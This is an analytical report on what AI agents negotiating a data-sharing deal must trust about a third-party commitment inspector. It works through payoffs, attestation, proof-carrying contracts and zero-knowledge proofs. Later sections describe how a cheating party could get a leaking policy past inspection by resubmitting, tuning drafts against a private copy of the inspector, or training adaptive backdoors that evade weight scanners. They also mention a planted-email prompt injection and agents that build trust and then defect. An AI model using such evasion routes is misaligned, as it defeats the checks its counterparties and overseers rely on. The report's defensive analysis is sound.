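# What negotiating AI agents must trust about a third-party commitment inspector

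## Why two AI agents would use an inspector, and what it is

A commitment inspector is a third party that examines an agent's private policy and reports only pass or fail, according to whether the policy keeps a stated commitment. Two AI agents (AI systems that plan and act on someone's behalf) would use one when they could both gain from a deal whose value depends on how each behaves afterwards, but neither owner will let the other look inside its agent. A policy is everything that determines what an agent does: the model, its instructions, the code around it and its permissions. A commitment is a promise that a policy will, or will not, do a stated thing. The inspector does not propose or enforce terms.

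An inspector is a narrow kind of certifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "certification" for tools that make, verify and revoke claims about an agent. According to the paper, anyone who reads a certificate needs to check both that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with. An inspector handles only one claim, which the two parties have chosen together, about policies that stay private.

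### Two firms and their fault reports

Firm A and firm B build the same pump into the systems they install for customers, and each runs an agent that collects fault reports on the pump. If the firms pooled these reports, both would spot bad batches sooner. But a fault report also shows which customer has a failing system, and a rival's sales team could exploit that. So each firm promises that its agent will never pass the other firm's reports to its own sales system.

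If both firms keep the promise, each gains 10. If only one breaks it, that firm gains 15 and the other loses 20. If both break it, each gains 15 from the other's reports and loses 20 through its own, for a net payoff of −5. With no deal, both get 0. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 10, 10 | −20, 15 |
| **A breaks the promise** | 15, −20 | −5, −5 |

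These payoffs make the deal a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. By breaking its promise, A earns 15 rather than 10 if B keeps its promise, and −5 rather than −20 if B breaks it. B faces the same payoffs. Both firms can therefore expect to lose 5, and since either can walk away with 0, neither signs a one-off deal on the other's word.

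A firm that means to keep its promise gains 10 if the other firm does the same and loses 20 if it doesn't, so signing is better than walking away only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise. A firm that plans to break its promise gains 15 if the other keeps its promise and loses 5 if it doesn't, so signing is better whenever it thinks that chance is above one quarter. A firm's eagerness to proceed on trust alone is therefore, if anything, mild evidence that it plans to break its promise.

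The managers' good faith doesn't guarantee fair dealing either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a "specification-execution gap". A firm may commit to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how its agent interprets its task while running. A's directors could be sincere, and A's agent could still forward a report to sales because someone there asked it a reasonable-sounding question.

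### What could stand in for an inspector

The best-known formal answer uses no third party. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's text. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the pump deal, cooperating means keeping the promise. If both firms submit this program, both keep the promise and earn 10. If B submits anything else, even a version with one character changed, A's program breaks the promise, and B can get at most −5. Neither firm gains by switching programs, so Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. He also proved that program equilibria of a game played once can yield any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others could hold it down to.

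Exact copying is brittle, though, because two firms that wrote the same rule in different words would defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a sturdier program. It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit this program, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Two such programs cooperate with each other if their searches are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rebuilt much of this theory in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

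Checking each other's source code does not carry over easily to agents built on large neural networks. Each agent would have to show its policy to the other, which the firms refused to do. The policy is also hard to read, because most of what determines the agent's behaviour is in the model's weights, a huge array of numbers rather than a set of rules that could be compared or used in proofs. The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that early discussions of AI systems checking each other's source code assumed compact, legible designs, while training has tended to produce opaque ones.

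The most encouraging figures on machine reading come from Python scripts, which are far easier to read than a model's weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 human-written strategies in Python and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 88% right when the researchers masked the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every identifier in the code. Newer models would presumably do better. But the models did significantly worse on strategies that involve chance, and a deployed language model's behaviour usually involves chance. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's policy. This makes the policy easier to read, but the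 other side still has to disclose it.

In Tennenholtz's setting, one computer compares the programs and then runs them, so the text it compares is certain to be the text it runs. Two firms that run agents on their own servers have no such guarantee. This report uses "binding" to mean whatever guarantees that the policy someone examined is the policy that later acts.

Reputation is the usual substitute for inspection, and it works best between parties who meet often and can see what the other did. Reid and colleagues describe agents that build up trust over many dealings and then defect when the stakes are highest, a pattern they call last-mile betrayal. They also note that reputation needs a persistent identity, because an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new name. A more basic problem in the pump deal is that B might never learn that A had defected. B would see only a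 lost customer, and customers leave for many reasons. A's good record from last year is also weak evidence, because A was running a different model then.

Courts come closest, since both firms are legal persons even if their agents are not. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each side binds itself to honour the terms if the other does, much like Tennenholtz's rule. Suppose a court would make A pay B 30, the full difference between the 10 B was promised and the −20 it got, and B can prove a breach with probability *q*. A then expects 15 − 30*q* from breaking its promise, which is less than the 10 it gets from keeping it if *q* exceeds one sixth. So if the firms expect to prove even one breach in five and to collect in full, an ordinary contract may be enough to deter a deliberate breach, and they can save the inspector's fee.

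Reaching one in six is difficult. The evidence is in A's logs, and Reid and colleagues note that without shared infrastructure nobody can link records across two organisations. They add that dispute resolution runs only at human speed. A penalty also does little to prevent a breach that no manager intended. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, observe that the law does not generally recognise an agent as a legal person, that imposing obligations on it would not by itself give it a reason to comply, and that compensation cannot undo every harm.

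*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a scheme meant to make breaches easier to prove. An agent's provider puts money behind a list of precisely specified promises, and a verifier reviews the agent's logs when a user complains of a violation. After the agents were altered to write explicit records of authorisations and security-relevant actions, the scheme detected 79.8% of the runs that contained violations, far above one in six. But the process starts only after someone notices a breach, and in the pump deal B may have nothing to notice, whereas an inspector does its work before any report changes hands.

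### How an inspector differs from a mediator

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that takes messages from the players and then recommends moves to them or makes the moves on their behalf. A mediator between the pump firms might suggest that they share only reports older than six months, or might hold both sets of reports and release them in matched batches. The firms bring an inspector a finished promise and two policies, and it reports only whether each policy keeps the promise. Trusting it on that matter of fact is narrower than trusting a mediator's judgement of what is fair or sensible.

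*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a similar central party, which verifies commitments but does not punish, on the reasoning that agents with very different preferences about rules could still accept it. The essay's main concern is that such a party might need far more computing power than the agents it examines, and the expense of running it could cancel out the gains from the deals. Ciliberto and colleagues instead put their third party at a gate that lets an action run only if a proof comes with it, so nobody needs to examine the policy.

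An inspector also does not judge whether the deal is a good one, so it could equally check a promise not to undercut the other firm's prices. Duclaux and colleagues worry about this kind of cooperation, and they use the prisoner's dilemma to represent agents that collude when they should be checking on each other. They modelled partial transparency, in which each program receives some information about the other but not its full text. Their model reduces to program equilibrium with full information and to the original game with none. In their experiments, more transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation. An inspector's report provides very little transparency, only one bit for each policy, and the deal depends on that bit being right.

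### One inspection, step by step

The firms first agree on the commitment. "Never pass the other firm's reports to the sales system" leaves unclear whether the rule covers a summary of the reports, or an email to an engineer whose inbox the sales team can read. Ciliberto and colleagues note that enforcing the clauses of their formal contracts cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. So the firms are trusting from the start that the wording covers the harm they fear.

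Each firm then submits its policy, which consists of the model, the instructions, the code, and the full list of tools and permissions. The submission has to be complete because one extra tool or a small add-on file of weights can change what the agent does. Each firm trusts the other to leave nothing out and the inspector not to show the material to anyone.

The inspector then checks the policy. It might read the code and permissions, run the agent on invented fault reports and watch where they go, or ask an AI model to judge the whole policy, which makes it an AI inspector. For some promises, a mathematical proof could replace judgement. The agents must trust the inspector most at this step. It can pass a policy that breaks the commitment (a false pass) or fail one that keeps it (a false fail). It may hold one firm to a softer standard than the other. If it is an AI, its training may have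 given it aims that differ from its job.

Chan and colleagues advise that a certificate should claim only what the science can establish. They give an example of something hard to establish, which is whether an agent will ever violate a constraint. Certifying the firms' promise would require establishing this, because the promise includes the word "never". They also describe a simpler failure by TRUSTe (later TrustARC), which issued privacy seals to websites but often did none of the checks it claimed to make. Evidence from 2009 suggested that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the firm that plans to break its promise is more willing to sign.

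The inspector then reports pass or fail on each policy to both firms. They trust that the report matches the finding and that nobody has paid or pressed the inspector to change it. Even a one-word report reveals information, because if B's policy fails, A learns that the inspector thinks B's agent would have broken the promise. A firm that may resubmit as often as it likes can also use the reports to work towards a policy that passes but still leaks.

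If both policies pass, the firms deploy their agents and fault reporting begins. Each firm then depends on the binding between the policy that passed and the agent that the other firm runs. B knows that A's submitted policy passed, but it also needs to know that A is running that policy today and will still be running it next month, after A's engineers have updated the model. An agent's credentials don't show this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identity while it runs a compromised model.

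Hardware can supply part of the missing link. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that runs code the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Attestation is the chip's signed statement of exactly which code it has loaded, and a remote party can check it, according to *AI Identity* (2026). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system called Omega that measures the base model, add-on weights and tools together and attaches the result to the messages agents send each other, which is close to what B would want from A. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis from the British public research funder ARIA, rates secure hardware as practical today but with weaker guarantees than cryptography that does similar jobs.

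The steps leave the firms with seven assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it enters | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The wording covers the harm | Agreeing | Both policies pass, and a firm still loses 20 by a route the promise left out |
| The firm submitted its whole policy, and that policy is the one that acts | Submitting, deploying | The pass describes an agent that nobody is running |
| The checks are correct | Checking | A false pass costs the other firm 20; a false fail costs each firm the 10 it would have gained |
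| The inspector is neutral | Checking | The errors fall on one firm and favour the other |
| Nobody has bought the report | Reporting | A firm that plans to break its promise spends part of its 15 on a pass |
| An AI inspector does the job it was given | Checking | Its record on test policies stops predicting its report on this one |
| The inspector keeps the policies secret | Submitting | A firm's rival learns what the firm refused to show it |

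Apart from secrecy, A must rely on six assumptions to infer from a pass that B will keep its promise. If A is 95% sure of each and treats them as independent, it can be about 74% sure that all six hold, a little above the two thirds it needs before signing. At 90% each, the figure drops to 53%. This estimate is crude because some of the assumptions will tend to fail together, since an inspector that one firm has bought is hardly neutral, and because B might keep its promise even if the inspection was worthless. Still, an inspector that looks fairly good on every count can leave A without the confidence it needs.

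## Stating exactly what a pass must prove

When B's policy passes, the inspector has established only that the files B handed over, checked on one day with the evidence then available, do not break one agreed sentence. To conclude that nobody in B's sales team will see A's fault reports, A must also believe that the sentence covers the harm, that B runs the files it handed over, that nothing else at B does what the sentence forbids, and that the evidence was genuine. A can be wrong about any of these even if the inspector makes no mistakes, so the firms do best to write out the full claim before they pay anyone to check it.

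### Four ways a correct pass can mislead

The wording of a promise can fail even when everyone obeys it. Suppose the promise is that B's agent will never pass A's reports to B's sales system, and it never does. But when A reports a failing pump at a hospital, the agent raises that hospital's "likely to need a pump" score in a marketing database, because a planner once asked it to keep the scores current. The sales system reads that database every night, so A loses its 20 even though the agent never passed on a report.

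Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar case from travel. A contract requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match, so an agent can satisfy every clause and leave a family with a useless trip. They call the missing property adequacy, which means that every situation that satisfies the clauses is also one the parties would call safe. They suggest that AI systems could help by drafting clauses, explaining them in ordinary language and searching for outcomes that comply but that nobody wanted, though they have not tested this. The search is probably the most useful part. The pump firms could do a version of it by hand, by trying to describe a day when nobody breaks a clause and B's sales team still rings A's customer.

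Binding fails when B runs something other than the policy it submitted, whether on purpose or because an engineer has swapped in a cheaper model. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that whoever hosts an agent can replace its model, alter its inputs or forge its outputs, and cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. The paper proposes a document that names the agent's model, each of its tools and the method for checking each one. A hash of the document (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the document changes) serves as the agent's identity, and each output carries evidence that it came from an agent with that configuration.

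Many agents call a commercial model over the internet, and the researchers favour what they call Web Proofs for these agents. An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing its contents and signs a commitment to the transcript. This usually costs less than three times as much as a direct call. The proof shows that a reply came from the model provider's server, but the researchers simply assume that the provider runs the model it advertises.

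The method also authenticates only the outputs that reach the person checking, since a host can always withhold the others. In the pump deal, the output that matters is a message from B's agent to B's own sales system, and B would never show A that message. Evidence about the replies A receives therefore helps A very little.

Completeness requires the claim to cover everything at B that could do the forbidden thing. B might faithfully run the agent that passed, while a nightly backup copies the agent's working folder into a data warehouse that feeds a sales dashboard. B might also run a second copy of the agent with one extra tool, or let next year's uninspected agent inherit the folder. Each of these breaks the deal without any fault in the policy that the inspector saw.

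It is better to make the promise about the reports themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish isolating an agent, so that it can act only through a controlled gate, from taking custody of a resource, so that the gate is the only way for anyone to reach it. With custody, the firms can promise that no process at B reads A's reports except through the gate, which covers both the backup script and next year's agent. Custody protects a report only until something has read it, so the agent that reads it must also work behind the gate.

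The evidence can also be false. Suppose the inspector runs B's agent on invented reports and checks where it sends them against an address list that B supplied. If B has listed a salesperson under "engineering", the agent can send reports to that salesperson and still pass every test.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees. Computational integrity means that the named program produced this output from this input. Data integrity means that the input came from the named source. An oracle, a component that fetches outside data for a program, can provide data integrity but can't ensure that the data is correct. For example, it can show that a report of rain in New York came from a certain website, but not that it is raining there. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a good proxy for trustworthy data. That helps less in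 the pump deal, because the staff directory belongs to B, and B has a reason to falsify it.

### Proving each action instead of judging the agent

Proof-carrying contracts, the method of Ciliberto and colleagues, avoid having to certify the "never" in the firms' promise. They prove something about each action when the agent asks to take it, and they need no theory of the agent.

For B's agent, the contract would describe the relevant state of the world, here a record, *Sent*, of every (report, recipient) pair where the report has gone to that recipient. The clause requires *Sent* to stay within an agreed set, *Allowed*. Each tool comes with a model of everything it might do. In the model of a tool that sends report *d* to recipient *r*, the call either leaves *Sent* unchanged or adds the pair (*d*, *r*).

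When the agent wants to send something, it submits the request together with a proof. The gate, which the researchers call the Airlock, works out for itself what the proof has to establish: starting from any permitted state that fits what the agent can see, every outcome in the tool's model must satisfy the clause. For the sending tool this boils down to

(*d*, *r*) ∈ *Allowed*.

The message is sent only after a small program checks the proof. If *r* is in the sales team, the statement is false, so no valid proof exists and the message is not sent.

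The state satisfies the clause when the contract starts, and every action that runs keeps it satisfied, so by induction the clause is never violated while the contract is open. Ciliberto and colleagues prove this for any sequence of requests, including requests from a malicious agent. In their worked example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays it commission, and a planted email tells it to send a passport to a strange address. The gate refuses both requests without detecting the conflict of interest or the attack.

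A tool's model must allow at least one outcome for the call being checked. Otherwise, "every outcome satisfies the clause" would be true of a call that the model doesn't cover. The proof must also cover whatever the gate's own housekeeping might do over a stated number of steps, because the world can change while the agent writes the proof and the gate checks it.

The firms' actual clause only requires looking up a name on a list, which an ordinary access rule could do much more simply. Proofs are worth the extra work when the safety of an action depends on context. Suppose the firms allowed summaries to go to anyone, provided that each summary drew on at least ten customers and would still do so if two of them withdrew. A fixed rule would have to anticipate every case, whereas an agent that supplies proofs only has to justify the summary it wants to send. The untrusted agent has to find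 the proof, which may be hard, but checking it is easy.

Ciliberto and colleagues name seven assumptions that the parties must still trust, and propose that someone be responsible for each. The table applies these assumptions to B's side of the pump deal, and its last column shows one plausible way to assign responsibility.

| Assumption | What it means for A's reports at B | Who could answer for it |
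|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | The checker's developers |
| Coverage | The sending tool does nothing that its model omits, such as saving a copy to an archive | Whoever wrote the tool |
| Start and control | The contract starts with no forbidden message on record, and the gate's own steps preserve the clause | The gate's builder |
| Execution integrity | The gate runs exactly the request it checked | The gate's operator |
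| Fidelity | The record of sent reports matches what really left | B's mail and storage suppliers |
| Adequacy | The clause covers the harm | Both firms |
| Isolation | The agent has no other way out | The gate's operator |

The table still contains all four gaps, listing wording as adequacy, binding as execution integrity, completeness as isolation, and false evidence as fidelity. But no row concerns the agent's intentions, so the firms can examine the gate once and reuse the result for every later agent, including one that nobody has inspected. They can use attestation to check which version of the gate's software is running. For each row, they can then decide whether to prove it, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing, or accept the risk in writing.

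The guarantee doesn't cover what an outside model provider sees. If B's agent runs on such a provider's model, the provider receives A's reports with every prompt, however carefully the gate controls the tools. Ciliberto and colleagues say that proof-carrying contracts are useful only if people can write the contracts and agents can find the proofs with acceptable effort, and they report no measurements of either. Their theory covers one agent under one contract, but the pump firms could perhaps use a separate contract for each firm's agent, because the two sets of reports don't overlap.

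### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

Several of these schemes rely on Lean, whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to verify protections for the long-term memory of language-model agents, warns that the kernel certifies the formal statements but doesn't show that they match the deployed software. A product described as "verified in Lean" may therefore differ from what was proved. *PerMIT*'s Lean proofs cover the guarantee for a single user, but not its protocol for several parties or its probability bounds. It also documents ten differences between the formal model and the design. Formalisation turned up errors in the specification, which is a fair argument for formalising a commitment even if nobody ever runs the proofs.

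*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) also separates what the kernel checks from the transfer of results from the model to a real system. That transfer needs its own assumptions, including that the software hooks monitoring the agent catch everything it does.

Suppose A takes the proof as certain, and is 95% sure of the wording, 90% of the binding, 80% of completeness and 95% of the evidence. If these are independent, A can be 65% sure that B will keep its promise, just short of the two thirds it needs. Raising completeness alone to 90% brings the total to 73%. A should spend any further money on finding the backup script, because it already takes the proof as certain and a second proof checker would add nothing.

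Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, builds this kind of trust into a mathematical model of stag hunts. In these games, cooperating is best if the others cooperate, but defecting is safer if they might not. Every agent goes through a common wrapper, where it makes a binding attestation that it will cooperate or defect. Ondras proves that attesting to cooperation is then never worse than attesting to defection, and sometimes better. The proof covers every two-player stag hunt and a family of larger ones.

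The theorem does not apply directly to the pump deal as it stands, because the deal is a prisoner's dilemma. A weak court, in which a firm can prove one breach in five and then collects 30, turns it into a stag hunt. If the other firm keeps its promise, keeping yields 10 and breaking yields 9. If the other firm breaks its promise, keeping yields −20 + 6 = −14, while breaking still yields −5 because the two claims cancel. Once both have signed, a firm does better by keeping its promise only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will, so a binding handshake would be quite valuable here.

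The theorem applies only if the oracle, which in the pump deal would be the inspector, is truthful. Ondras states truthfulness as a formal condition and gives a worked example of an oracle that meets it and a counterexample that fails it, which shows that the condition excludes some oracles. Hardware attestation appears only as a design sketch. The formal condition makes the theorem's dependence on a truthful inspector explicit, but it doesn't show that any real inspector is truthful.

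### Zero-knowledge proofs between agents

Both firms want to keep their data private. Unlike an ordinary proof, a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Gopalakrishna (2026) built a working gateway, described in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, through which agents exchange such proofs about predicates, or simple yes-or-no conditions.

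In his main example, a trading agent must show that a client's order is no larger than a cap of $10 million without revealing that it is $7.35 million. The agent first publishes a commitment to the amount *v*,

*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and *r* is a random number. The commitment hides *v*, but the agent can't later open it as a different amount. The checker computes cap·*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to cap − *v*, and the agent proves that both *v* and cap − *v* lie between 0 and 2³². If *v* were above the cap, cap − *v* would be negative, which in this arithmetic wraps round to an enormous number outside the range, and the proof would fail.

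On one virtual processor core, a 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 milliseconds to check, and it was 608 bytes long. Each proof is tied to a particular request, action and pair of agents, so an agent cannot reuse it elsewhere. Gopalakrishna tried tampering, replay and editing the log afterwards, and the system caught all three. It also rejected 2,000 randomised forgeries, which he presents as a sanity check on the code, since the security depends on the underlying cryptography. Only a governance team can sign a new predicate, because a hijacked agent that could write its own would register a looser one and comply with it.

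The pump firms could use a set-membership predicate. Each time B's agent forwards one of A's reports, it would prove that the recipient is on the agreed list, without showing A its staff directory. But the proof covers only the recipient that B committed to, so B can commit to "engineering", prove that engineering is on the list, and send the report to sales. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap, in which a predicate proof ties a statement to a committed value but not to the system the value should have come from.

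His remedy runs the program that makes the proof inside a TEE, where it reads the value directly from the source. The chip's attestation includes a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof includes a fingerprint of the attestation, so nobody can substitute a different commitment or attestation. He has tested this only with a mock attestation authority whose master key anyone can derive. The test shows that the parts fit together, but he says the mock establishes no security property.

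Real hardware would show which program read the value, provided that the attestation covers everything that runs, but not what input the program was given. Gopalakrishna's design therefore requires an encrypted channel from the source that ends inside the TEE. In the pump deal the source is B's own mail server, so even a perfect channel would deliver whatever B's server sends.

### Why a proof about code does not identify the agent

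Suppose B goes further and proves, in zero knowledge, that it has a program with fingerprint *h* and that this program never sends a report to sales. The proof is valid even if B runs a different program, because it doesn't establish which program B runs.

To connect the two, B would have to prove that each message is the output of program *h* on a given input. That is a proof of computational integrity, and for a language model it takes a great deal of computation. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model, roughly 145,000 times as long as his predicate proof took. Grigor and colleagues estimate the general overhead of cryptographic proofs at 100 to 10,000 times the original computation, and consider them practical only for small models and tools. Attestation by a TEE establishes the same link with far less computation, but it requires trusting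 the chip's maker.

Even if proving every message took little compute, B could run program *h* to produce the messages A sees and run another program over the same reports for the sales team. Cryptography can prove that one computation took place, but that proof can't rule out a different computation on another server. Only control over access to the reports can do that, and someone has to check that control by inspecting how B has set up its systems. Gopalakrishna notes of his own gateway that no proof system constrains an endpoint people can still reach without a proof.

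### The claim written out

A pass worth relying on must therefore specify several things that "B's policy keeps the commitment" leaves open. The table lists them for B's side, and A's side is the same with the roles reversed.

| Part of the claim | General form | For A's reports at B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Everything that can reach the protected thing | Every process at B that can read A's reports |
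| Fingerprint | A hash of all that the inspector examined | Model and version, instructions, code, tools, permissions, and the gate's software |
| Forbidden event | Something a record could show | A report, or a summary drawn from fewer than ten customers, goes to an account outside the agreed list |
| Route | Why no other path exists | Only the gate holds the key to the stored reports |
| Evidence | Each item, its source and who fetched it | Staff directory, access settings and logs, which the inspector read directly from B's servers |
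| Expiry | A date, and the changes that end the pass early | Thirty days, or any change to a fingerprinted part |
| Basis | What is proved, judged or assumed | Proved: each recipient is on the list. Judged: no other copies exist. Assumed: B's directory is accurate |

Put together as one statement, the pass on B would be:

> For thirty days, or until any fingerprinted part changes, no process at B that can read A's fault reports will send a report, or a summary drawn from fewer than ten customers, to an account outside the agreed list. This claim depends on a proof for each message that passes the gate, the inspector's judgement that no copy of the reports exists outside the gate, and the assumption that B's staff directory is accurate.

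This is much less reassuring than "pass", but A can act on it. If A is worried about the directory, it can ask for a sample of names to call. If B refuses to put the reports behind any gate, the part of the claim about routes proves nothing, and A again has to judge B's agent and trust B about everything else.

Commitments about recipients, amounts, counts and dates are easy to put in this form. A promise that B's sales team will learn nothing from the reports is much harder, because no single event breaks it. Testing it would mean comparing what the sales team sees with what it would have seen had the reports been different. Computer scientists call the strict version non-interference, and it suits processes that are cut off from each other. But the pump firms want B's engineers to act on the reports, and the engineers' orders for spare parts will eventually reach sales. The strict promise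 would soon be false, and a looser one ("nothing useful") requires judgement.

An open-ended duty such as "B will share its own fault reports" is never definitely broken, because B can always say that the next report is on its way. A gate that checks one step at a time can enforce only rules whose breach can be detected at a definite moment. A deadline provides that moment. If the deadline passes without a report, the gate can close the contract and refund any deposit, but it can't make B send the report.

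Some promises concern purpose or quality, such as using the reports "only for safety" or sending customers only "appropriate" messages. Gopalakrishna accepts that such criteria don't reduce cleanly to arithmetic, and that his gateway can record an AI judge's input and answer but can't prove the answer right. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties name an expert when they sign, for instance a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose recorded verdict then counts as the truth. A proof can then establish that the expert answered yes, but only testing the expert, including on cases B has written to get a yes, can show whether that answer deserves any weight.

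## Testing whether the inspector's checks are correct

Once the firms have written out the claim, A needs to know how often the inspector is wrong. The false-pass rate is the share of promise-breaking policies that the inspector passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of promise-keeping policies that it fails. How much error A can tolerate depends on the payoffs and how many firms cheat.

### How low the false-pass rate must be

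Suppose half of the policies that firms submit keep the promise, and the inspector passes 95% of those. If it also passes a share *f* of the policies that break the promise, then the chance that a passed policy is honest is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *f*) = 0.95 / (0.95 + *f*).

A, which means to keep its own promise, should sign only if this chance is at least two thirds.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a passed policy is honest | A's expected gain from signing |
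|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 8.5 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.8 |
| 47.5% | 67% | 0 |
| 60% | 61% | −1.6 |
| 95% | 50% | −5 |

At a 60% false-pass rate, A should refuse the deal even though B has passed. Surprisingly, though, A would break even with an inspector that missed nearly half of all cheats.

The false-pass rate must be much lower when fewer firms are honest. If only one policy in ten keeps the promise, the rate has to stay below about 5.3%. This case matters because a firm that plans to break its promise is more willing to sign, so the firms inspected may well be less likely than average to keep their promises.

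A's other doubts, about the wording, the binding, completeness and the evidence, also lower the false-pass rate A can accept. Even in the better of the two earlier cases, they left A only 73% sure of B, and that figure assumed the check was never wrong. If the check can err, A must multiply the 73% by the chance in the table, and the product must be at least two thirds. If half of policies are honest, the false-pass rate must therefore be about 9% or less.

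False fails can do nearly as much harm as false passes, because the deal goes ahead only if both policies pass, so a false fail on either one blocks it. With half of policies honest and both error rates at 5%, raising the false-pass rate by one percentage point lowers an honest A's average payoff by about 0.095, and raising the false-fail rate by one point lowers it by about 0.09. When only one policy in five is honest, an increase in the false-pass rate lowers the payoff about five times as much as an equal increase in the false-fail rate.

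### When the other firm chooses what to submit

So far B's policy has been a random draw, which suits a firm whose agent leaks by accident. A firm that cheats on purpose decides based on the false-pass rate, *f*. If A is honest and has passed, an honest B expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and a cheating B expects 15*f*. If B loses only the deal when it fails, cheating has the higher expected payoff once *f* exceeds 9.5/15, about 63%. If B is only 95% sure that A is honest, the threshold falls to about 58%.

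That assumes a fail is final. Suppose B may submit twice, and the inspector judges each submission afresh. B can then try the cheating policy first and submit an honest one if it fails. Its expected payoff is 15*f* + 9.5(1 − *f*), compared with 9.975 for two honest attempts, so cheating first is better for B once *f* exceeds 8.6%. With three attempts the threshold falls to about half of one percent, and no inspector of language-model agents seems likely to keep *f* that low. The rule on resubmission may therefore matter more than the inspector's skill.

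A small charge for each fail solves much of this problem. With two attempts and a false-pass rate of 20%, a charge of 1 makes honesty the better choice again and costs an honest firm only about 0.05 on average. The firms could also agree that A sees every fail, so A can walk away after the first.

### Ordinary policies and policies built to pass

An inspector will usually offer a false-pass rate measured on test policies. If it caught all five cheating policies in a test, A can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate for similar policies is below 45%, which is under the 47.5% in the table. A test that small would be enough if B's policy were similar to those tested, but B may have built its policy to pass the inspection.

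An attacker who adapts to a check can defeat it, as work on backdoors shows. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a check that reads a model's weights without running the model and names a word fragment from the trigger. On two small language models, it succeeded for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the check, it succeeded for 0 of 16, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. An inspector that relied on this check alone would go from passing almost no backdoored models to passing nearly all of them, without any change in its method.

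Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a more practical scanner. It samples text from a suspect model, which may have memorised some of the poisoned examples, and looks for likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed output, a false-pass rate of about 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That false-pass rate is low enough for A if the scan is its only worry, but slightly too high once A counts its other doubts. Thirteen clean models is also a small sample, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no alarms on them about one time in eighteen.

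The same scanner's premise did badly on a different hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 samples drawn from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with that trigger. The trigger was simply vaguer than a fixed phrase, and nobody had designed the behaviour to beat the scanner.

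B can also cheat by trying many drafts on a private copy of the inspector and submitting one that passes. Suppose each cheating draft has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64% with 20 drafts and over 99% with 100. If every cheating firm tries 100 drafts, a pass lowers A's confidence that B is honest from 50% to 49%, because the inspector occasionally fails honest firms by mistake, while cheating firms almost always find a draft that passes.

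A should ask how often the inspector passes policies written by people who were paid to get cheats past it and who had the same access, time and number of attempts that B will have. The pass rate for ordinary policies alone gives A very little evidence of how the inspector will perform if B intends to cheat.

### What no general method can decide

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

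In the pump deal, for any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P and then, if P finishes, sends one of A's reports to sales. The agent breaks the promise exactly when P finishes. An inspector that was right about every agent could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out only an inspector that is always right and always answers. An inspector may instead fail every policy that it can't prove safe, which produces some false fails but no false passes. The gate in proof-carrying contracts does this for single actions. The theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word and reads a limited input, so in principle an inspector could try every input. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words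 allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different messages of a thousand words.

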